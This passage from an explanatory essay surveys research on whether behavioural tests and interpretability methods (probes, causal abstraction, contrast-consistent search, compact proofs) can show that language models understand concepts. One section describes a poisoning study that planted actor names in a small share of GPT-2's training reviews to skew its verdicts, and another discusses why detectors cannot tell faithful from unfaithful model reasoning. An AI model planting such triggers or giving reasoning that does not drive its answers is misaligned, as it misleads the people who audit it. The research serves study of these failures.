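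Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies to Block with a similar argument about conversation. A generous estimate of the universe's storage capacity is 10<sup>200</sup> bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a conversation of about 670 characters has around 10<sup>200</sup> possible versions. People speak that much in under a minute, so a machine that relied on memorised replies would run out of storage within a minute of conversation.

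A tester of a real machine has to infer statistically, from its answers to random questions, how it would answer the rest. If a machine could handle no more than half of all possible questions, the chance that it would handle more than 75 per cent of 1,000 random ones is less than 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. This inference requires that the machine had no access to the questions in advance. Someone who reads only a transcript cannot tell whether the tester arranged the questions beforehand. Published tests call for caution for the same reason, since they may have been in a model's training data.

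The argument from size also applies to inaccurate models. A table that gave the right total for only 1 per cent of Levesque's lists would still need 10<sup>198</sup> entries. A model that always guessed the most likely total would be right only about three times in 100 billion. A model that got 1 per cent of random lists right would therefore have to be calculating in some way.

Consistency alone provides no such evidence, because a machine that gives 0 for every list passes the swap test. Requiring sensitivity as well does not help much. A short program could sort the twenty numbers by size and then scramble them into a 12-digit output by a fixed recipe. Its output would be the same for every order of the list and would nearly always change when a number changed, but the program would not be adding.

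The argument from size therefore shows that a successful model must compress the task into something much smaller than a table, but not how the model compresses it. Levesque thinks this hardly matters for addition, since any feasible procedure that takes the numbers apart and works for every list would count as adding. His view is less convincing for concepts without an exact definition. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that good conversation proves intelligence.

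### When two mechanisms get the same score

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on behavioural tests. The paper studies the reasoning that many language models write out before answering. This reasoning is faithful if it produces the answer, and researchers have built programs to detect whether it does. A behavioural detector edits the question or the reasoning, records the model's responses, and converts them into a score.

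The theorem concerns two mechanisms, one with faithful reasoning and one whose reasoning has no effect on the answer. If both respond identically to every edit the detector can make, the detector must give them the same score, because the score depends only on the record of their responses, which is the same for both.

The theorem assumes that two mechanisms respond identically to one kind of test, and shows that neither more tests of that kind nor a cleverer analysis can then separate them. It does not show that any two real mechanisms respond identically, or that such pairs are common. Mohammad and colleagues point out that a wider range of edits or a look at the model's internal states might separate them. For example, the add-one test can separate quus from addition, although the swap test cannot.

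A puzzle in *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. A model sees that [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], then has to transform [5, 6]. It might double every number, or it might use separate rules to double the first and second numbers. Both approaches give the same answer for any two-number list, but a list of three might separate them. Ma and colleagues instead ask the model to state its rule and have another language model judge whether that rule is the simplest general one, needlessly complicated, or invalid. This adds useful evidence only if the model actually used the rule it stated, which is what faithfulness detectors try to determine.

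### The Clock and the Pizza

Two models that give the same answer to every possible question can't be told apart by their answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks that learned addition modulo 59 by what seemed to be two different algorithms. There are only 3,481 possible questions, and any two networks that answer all of them correctly give identical answers, whichever algorithm they use.

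Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. In the Clock, the method Nanda and colleagues had found, the network adds the two numbers' angles by multiplying their coordinates. In the Pizza, the network instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives the total, 6. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in, as if the circle were a pizza. It can do this with averages and absolute values, without multiplying one number by the other.

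The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the totals are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some nearly are. The weakness is visible in the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c, where w depends on how the numbers are spaced around the circle:

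- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, which makes all the scores small. Swapping a and b leaves both formulas unchanged, so both algorithms pass the swap test.

Zhong and colleagues found other ways to tell the networks apart.

| Measure | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
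| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

A gradient describes how an answer's score would change if the internal point for one of the numbers moved slightly. In the Pizza, only the midpoint between the two points matters, so moving either point has the same effect, but in the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Gradient symmetry is 100 per cent when the two effects always match. The swap test cannot detect this difference because it only exchanges the input numbers, while the gradient measure moves a point to positions that no input produces.

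Distance irrelevance is 0 if the right answer's score depends only on the difference between a and b, and nearer to 1 if that difference has little effect. A tester who could see the scores for the right answers could calculate it without looking inside the network, and so could distinguish these networks by behaviour alone. Seeing only the final answers would not be enough to distinguish them.

The networks also fail differently when damaged. Both arrange the numbers around several circles, in a different order on each, so one circle can make up for another's weaknesses. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on this difference.

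Later research disputes that these are different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of learned circuits by studying whole groups of neurons, and concluded that both types of network use the same algorithm, with equivalent internal representations.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the shared algorithm as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours answers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the combined output of the groups singles out one answer.

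The two mechanisms still differ in the ways measured, so whether they count as the same depends on how much detail one includes. Neither is a wrong mechanism for addition in any case, because both respond to what the total depends on and can give reliable answers. Anyone who defines understanding so that only one of them qualifies would need to give a reason.

### Addition by rules of thumb

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to add in a less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two versions of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J. To find out which neurons affected the answer, they replaced a neuron's activity during one problem with its activity during another.

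In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers did most of the computation for each type of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron activated for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. For 226 − 68, several rules each raised the score of 158 slightly, and together they made it the highest-scoring answer.

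Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems that rule covered by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero from the earliest version tested onward. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method that later disappeared.

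Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people could recognise, so they may have missed a more abstract organisation. The models also process each of the numbers tested as a single unit, and a model that processes digits separately might add differently. In a later example of partial methods working together, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways to add.

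This is not obviously the wrong way to add. The model's size does not rule out memorisation, because its eight billion parameters could store all of the roughly 500,000 sums of two whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less. But there are more than 150 of these sums for each of the 3,200 important neurons, so most of these neurons must help with many sums, as one would expect if they follow rules.

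Several rules together can also determine an answer that none of them determines alone. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. The modular addition networks also combine groups of neurons that are not enough on their own to produce the answer, and researchers readily call that an algorithm.

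The better objection is that many of the rules are narrow. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not help with seven-digit sums. Levesque counts a procedure as addition only if it works for any list of numbers, or would after a trivial change, and these rules would fail that standard. On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the rules together might still give the model a shallow understanding of the small sums for which they are reliable.

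The models' mistakes also fit this description. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the smaller Llama 3 model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant rules on average, but those rules gave the right answer less total support. The model seems to have had relevant rules that did not work well enough, which suggests an imprecise method of adding more than a method of doing something else.

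### The actors' names

A wrong mechanism is easier to specify in a model that judges film reviews. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to label review extracts as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. The altered reviews made up about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 25,000 training reviews. They then tested the model on the same reviews with different names.

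| Type of review | Name linked to positive reviews | Original name | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% correct | 54.3% correct |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% correct | 87.4% correct |

With the original names, the model was right 77 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92 per cent when the name matched the verdict, as in training, and fell to 44 per cent, worse than guessing, when the name was linked to the wrong verdict. An ordinary test with the same link between names and verdicts would therefore have given the model a higher score for relying on the wrong evidence. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained the planted names, the model misclassified every review whose name was linked to the wrong verdict.

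Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the model's late layers. These heads responded to the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. To check this, they copied the activity along this path from a run with the negative actor's name into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57 per cent of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69 per cent of the rise on negative ones. Disabling the heads greatly reduced the effect of the names and did little harm to other classifications.

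Unlike the rules for arithmetic, which are incomplete but use features that help determine the answer, the rule about actors uses something irrelevant to whether a review is positive. It can still produce right answers, and Queloz and Beckmann cite it as a reason not to infer a general and reliable mechanism from success.

A behavioural test can still reveal this mechanism. The model fails badly on an invariance test that changes the actor's name, but a tester who changed only the film's title or the length of the review might never notice the problem. Eshuijs and colleagues also developed a method that traces the heads' early decisions back to particular words, which could help a tester choose which words to change.

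### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A model can also describe a concept correctly and then misuse it. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it did not.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues use such cases to question whether exams designed for people are valid for models. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and call the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For instance, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way.

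A few questions can test whether a person understands a concept if no one who misinterprets it would answer them all correctly. A smallest such set is called a "keystone". In symbols, if f is an interpretation a person might have, f* is the correct one, and f agrees with f* on the keystone, then f = f*. The same test works for models if every way they might misinterpret the concept is also a way people might. Otherwise, a model could pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

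The last-digit adding machines show that what a test establishes depends on which mistakes are possible. Suppose people only ever misunderstood this kind of addition by multiplying or by adding an extra 1. The single question 2 + 3 would then be a keystone, because both mistakes give 6 instead of 5. But of the 10<sup>55</sup> commutative machines, 10<sup>54</sup> answer that question correctly, and only one of those always adds correctly.

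To measure how often models fail this way, the researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
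| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate for the first task is twice the share of wrong answers, so random guessing scores 1. The models therefore recognised examples much better than chance, but far less reliably than their definitions would suggest.

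The researchers also tested each model's consistency by having it produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate conversation. On the same scale, where 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time, yet it misjudged about 24 per cent of the examples in the main test and failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks. It may have had stable but mistaken ideas of some concepts, like the pupil with the faulty carrying rule, or it may have produced simple examples that were easy to judge.

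In another experiment, models that had correctly answered a question about a concept wrote new questions about it. They answered these, sometimes with a deliberate error, and then graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But careless grading errors would count too, so the figure is a lower bound on mistakes rather than on misunderstanding.

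The premise about people is also questionable. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students can pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by simulating stricter keystones that also required correct answers about several examples. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further examples. But the researchers did not measure how often people who give a correct definition fail the same tasks. They looked at examples of the models' errors and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them.

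Queloz and Beckmann accept the results but interpret them differently. People who can explain a concept can usually also recognise and produce examples of it. In a model, these abilities may depend on different mechanisms, so one can work well while another works badly. On this view, GPT-4o's correct explanation of the rhyme scheme may reflect real but partial understanding that is poorly connected to its ability to write verse. Calling this understanding an illusion would assume that understanding requires all these abilities together.

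If the abilities to explain a concept, recognise examples of it and produce them can occur separately, a tester who wants to certify all three has to test each one. For the same reason, an inaccurate model that fails to produce examples may still be able to recognise them, so its failure is weaker evidence that it does not understand the concept.

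## Whether tests on internal states close the gap

Behavioural tests don't establish how a model produces its answers, so one might hope to find out by examining its internal states. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor with an unusual case. Even a model's record with similar cases would not help this doctor, who would need to know what is wrong with the patient to decide which cases are similar.

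Researchers can record and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain. But they still have to work out what the numbers represent, and each method for doing so can produce false positives in its own way.

### Reading a concept from internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, they run it on sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They record the model's activity for each word, train the probe to predict the label from that activity, and test it on new sentences. The classifier that found the correct signs inside three of the subtracting models was a probe.

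A probe's high accuracy may show only that the probe has learned the task. Suppose one layer of a network stores two digits without adding them. A large probe could memorise the last digit of the sum for all 100 pairs, then predict it from that layer without error.

A linear probe given only the two digits can't always find the last digit of their sum. It scores each possible answer by adding one number that depends on the first digit to another that depends on the second. The pairs (1, 2) and (6, 7) have sums ending in 3, while (1, 7) and (6, 2) have sums ending in 8. Both sets contain the same first digits and the same second digits, so an answer's scores for the two pairs add up to the same total in each set. The probe therefore can't score 3 above 8 for both of the first two pairs and 8 above 3 for both of the others, so it gets at least one of the four wrong. All 100 pairs of digits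 fall into 25 such groups, so a linear probe gets at most 75 right.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe learns by itself by giving it a meaningless task alongside the real one. Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo, the language model they studied, could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicted them must have memorised them. The difference between a probe's scores on the real and random labels is its selectivity.

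| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The larger network's score on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could learn almost any labels. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

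Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task unlike language and easy to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74 per cent on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the study suggested that the probe itself was learning little. A small gap between the two scores, or low selectivity, is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it does not prove that the model lacks the property.

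Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Similarly, a probe could read the correct sign from a subtracting model that never uses the sign.

### Swapping internal states

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing that quantity inside the network and seeing what happens to the answer. Geiger and colleagues developed a method that starts with a simple algorithm the network might follow. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

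Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It may add x and y first, store the result somewhere, and then add z. To test this, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity at the proposed location. One then runs it on (1, 2, 3), substituting the recorded activity at that location. If the location holds x + y, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. It would output 9 if the location held only x, 15 if it held the whole total, and 6 if the activity there had no effect.

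A single swap can mislead. A network that stored y + z would also answer 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Taking the activity from (4, 5, 9) instead would separate the two, since storing x + y still gives 12 but storing y + z gives 15. Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps)

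The algorithm doesn't have to be correct, which makes the method suitable for inaccurate models. For example, one could test whether a network follows the pupil's faulty carrying rule. But swaps can't always locate a fault. Suppose a network always answers x + y + z + 1. It might store x + y and add the extra 1 later, or store x + y + 1 and then add z correctly. The swap described above gives 13 in both cases, and every other swap of that stored value also gives the same answer in both.

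Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two language models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One model, based on Google's BERT, got 88 per cent of new pairs right, and its internal states partly matched a logical algorithm for the task. The other, an older kind of network called an LSTM, got 99 per cent of its training examples right but only 46 per cent of new ones, and its internal states did not match the algorithm.

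A high score means little if the proposed algorithm has hardly any structure. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They tested the hypothesis that a layer already held the total by replacing part of its activity with activity from another input. The hypothesis scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the model had not yet added anything. The replaced part was large enough to carry everything that affected the answer, so the model always produced the other input's total.

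More specific hypotheses did worse. Up to the fourth layer, the researchers could find each number separately. Between the fourth and 11th layers, the hypothesis that the model had added two of the numbers was only partly accurate, whichever two they chose. They concluded that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs, and proposed explaining each group of inputs with a different algorithm. Inputs that fit none of the structured algorithms remain unexplained, so a tester has to report how many inputs the explanation covers as well as how well it fits them.

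### When any network matches any algorithm

Networks seldom store a quantity in its own set of neurons, so researchers usually apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap part of the transformed values, and convert the result back. Most studies use a linear map, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test is empty. If the map can be any reversible function, it can make any network match any algorithm for its task perfectly, under five conditions:

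- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital pictures.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly how this works. Each input produces a different pattern of activity, so a map can label the pattern for (1, 2, 3) "x + y = 3, z = 3", even if the network never calculates x + y. Replacing the first part of this label with the first part of the label for (4, 5, 6) gives "x + y = 9, z = 3". The map then only has to convert the new label into a pattern that makes the network answer 12, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. All the information about which numbers to add first is therefore in the map.

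The fifth condition means that the theorem does not cover inaccurate networks, but the experiments include them. In one task, the goal was to determine whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For a trained network with over 99 per cent accuracy, linear maps matched the network to this algorithm much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly at every layer. With the most complex map, even an untrained network with random settings matched the algorithm on more than 80 per cent of swaps, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

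The other main experiment used several sizes of Pythia and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the first or the second friend is giving, then names the other one. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Yet Sutter and colleagues found maps that made untrained models of every size match the algorithm perfectly. They could also align the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn the task, but these matched the algorithm less closely than the untrained models did.

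A model that can't do a task can match the algorithm because the score comes from swaps between different inputs. Replacing an input's activity with itself through a reversible map changes nothing, so the network gives its usual answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the score on such swaps is ordinary accuracy. An untrained model might therefore score 100 per cent on swaps between different inputs and fail the task when run without edits. This gap is a warning that the edits may be supplying the answers, but it isn't proof, because a model with a sound mechanism that other components outweigh could show the same gap.

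A lookup table can pass any finite set of behavioural tests, and these results show a similar problem for tests on internal states. If a tester allows any map between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables, they can find a sound algorithm even in a network that has learned nothing. A perfect match found this way is therefore no evidence that an inaccurate model has a hidden competence.

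### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the match with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer non-linear map gave a nearly perfect match from the start, long before the model could do the task. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the model, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

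A linear map can also miss something real, because not every network stores information linearly. Researchers have found small networks that repeat sequences by storing each symbol's position in the size of a signal and its identity in the signal's direction. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case. Researchers can use a linear map if they have good reason to expect linear storage, but otherwise they have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires linear maps that never stretch a signal, so a map can't turn a faint trace into a strong match.

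Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the match was poor. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of locating the giver.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried. For example, a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing relations should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. A child who can tell the arrows apart but fails has at best an idea of sameness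 limited to certain objects. The paper also cites work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when a question was changed, for example by giving a price in a different currency.

An explanation of an inaccurate model should predict its errors as well as its correct answers. When an account of the pupil's carrying rule correctly predicts the pupil's wrong answer to a new sum, that is evidence for the account. Merely showing that a map makes the network produce right answers after a swap does not provide this kind of evidence.

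However, predicting where a network will depart from the correct algorithm doesn't settle whether those departures are errors. If a network wrongly treats one pair as matching, an algorithm with that exception built in fits the network better than the correct algorithm does, so Kripke's problem arises inside the network too. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the correct algorithm may still be preferable because it is simpler, as with the adding machine that made ten errors, or because the larger system tends to correct the exception.

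### Searching for consistent beliefs

Probes and swaps both require the tester to know the right answers or propose an algorithm. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) presented contrast-consistent search, a method designed to require neither. It takes the rule from the forecasting tests that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one, and applies it to internal activity.

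Each yes-or-no question becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher records the model's activity for both and adjusts it to remove the general difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". A linear probe then converts each text's activity into a probability that the text is true. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

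penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always gave 0.5 would have no penalty under the first part alone, but the second part adds 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the penalty does not single out knowledge. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe can give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has the property, and p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1 when it doesn't. Both parts of the penalty are then zero for every question. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and all of them score perfectly, although only one is right. A second theorem covers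 imperfect probes. With a slightly corrected penalty, one can change any probe's answers to any others without affecting its score.

These theorems show that useless probes can score as well as good ones, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe may also be too simple to detect some properties, such as an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In many of the 50 runs, the probe instead identified the added word every time.

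In a more realistic version, the text included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The probes may not have detected an opinion as such, since checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would have been enough. In a subtler experiment, the task was to name the topic of a text, after examples in which Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

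An ordinary probe trained on the right answers did well in all the experiments, so the correct information was still in the model. But contrast-consistent search was supposed to work without being given the right answers. The consistency rule also seems to have had little effect on the results. A standard technique that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activity varies most gave similar answers.

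Fry and colleagues, whose work Farquhar and colleagues discuss, tried to repair the method by changing the penalty. This improved accuracy, but the probabilities clustered around 0.5, which makes them hard to interpret as the model's degrees of belief. One could also add more rules of probability, just as a larger set of relations ruled out more of the adding machines. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own.

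If a search of a model's internal states finds answers that are consistent but inaccurate, those answers might be the model's mistaken beliefs, its representation of someone else's beliefs, or an irrelevant feature of the text. Consistency alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, whether the test uses the model's internal states or its outputs.

### Proofs from a mechanism

An account of a model's mechanism can also be the basis of a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could also test them all. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

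The networks work by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Copying is reliable except for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

To turn this account into a guarantee, the researchers wrote procedures that calculate a minimum accuracy from a network's internal settings, and proved that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. Each procedure relies on the explained parts of the mechanism and assumes that the unexplained parts lower accuracy as much as possible. The table gives the average results for four of the 102 procedures.

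| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the way attention rises with a number's size | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second method relies on a proof that if a network of this design is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on the rest. The method needs about four million times fewer calculations than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points.

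A short proof with a high guarantee is evidence that the account of the mechanism is good. A proof can skip most of the inputs only by using what they have in common. A wrong account would leave large parts unexplained, and assuming the worst case for those parts would lower the guarantee. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same number of calculations, but using one more fact about the mechanism doubles the guarantee. The guarantees also tended to be higher for networks in which attention depended more purely on the size of the number. A proof's shortness alone is not evidence of a good account, since a one-line proof can show that accuracy is at least zero.

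Small, unexplained errors have so far been a serious obstacle for this method. Errors in different parts of a network may largely cancel out in practice, but unless we can explain why, a proof has to assume that they add up. Gross and colleagues found that for one part of the network, this assumption made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Their networks also had only one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

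A proof of this kind certifies accuracy, so it is no use for a model that is usually wrong. If a network always answers with the largest number plus one, its accuracy is zero, and no sound proof can guarantee more. But the general form of the theorem allows scores other than accuracy, so one could try to prove that the network answers with the largest number plus one for at least 95 per cent of inputs.

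One could also certify a single component. If attention rose by a factor of exactly 3.4 with each increase of 1 in a number, the largest number would always get more than half of the attention. Its share would be smallest when the three other numbers were each lower by 1, and would then be 3.4/6.4, or 53 per cent. This would hold even if a later step always copied the wrong number, so the certificate would show that the network picks out the largest number, but not that it uses that number sensibly.

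### What internal evidence needs

Internal evidence supports a claim that an inaccurate model understands a concept only if the mapping from the model's internal activity to the concept is too simple to do the task itself, changing that activity changes the answer in the way the concept implies, and the same procedure fails on a model that lacks the ability. The claim must also cover only the kinds of input tested.

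The evidence about the random-walk model of Manhattan comes close to meeting these conditions. Averaging the activity at each intersection limits how much of the street layout the map could produce by itself, and the teleportation trials provided a causal test. The models trained on shortest routes serve as a control, because the same analysis found only poor maps in them. The causal test was narrow, though, because every trial began one move from the destination. If the 200 trials were a random sample, the success rate for such cases would be roughly 88 to 96 per cent, but that range would not measure success on longer trips.

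The evidence about GPT-2 XL and closing brackets is less complete, because using the right answers to choose which heads to strengthen might itself have supplied some of the ability. One test would be to apply the same procedure to an untrained copy of the model. If the copy also began to close brackets correctly, the original result would be no evidence of hidden competence. If it did not, the case that GPT-2 XL already had most of what it needed would be much stronger.
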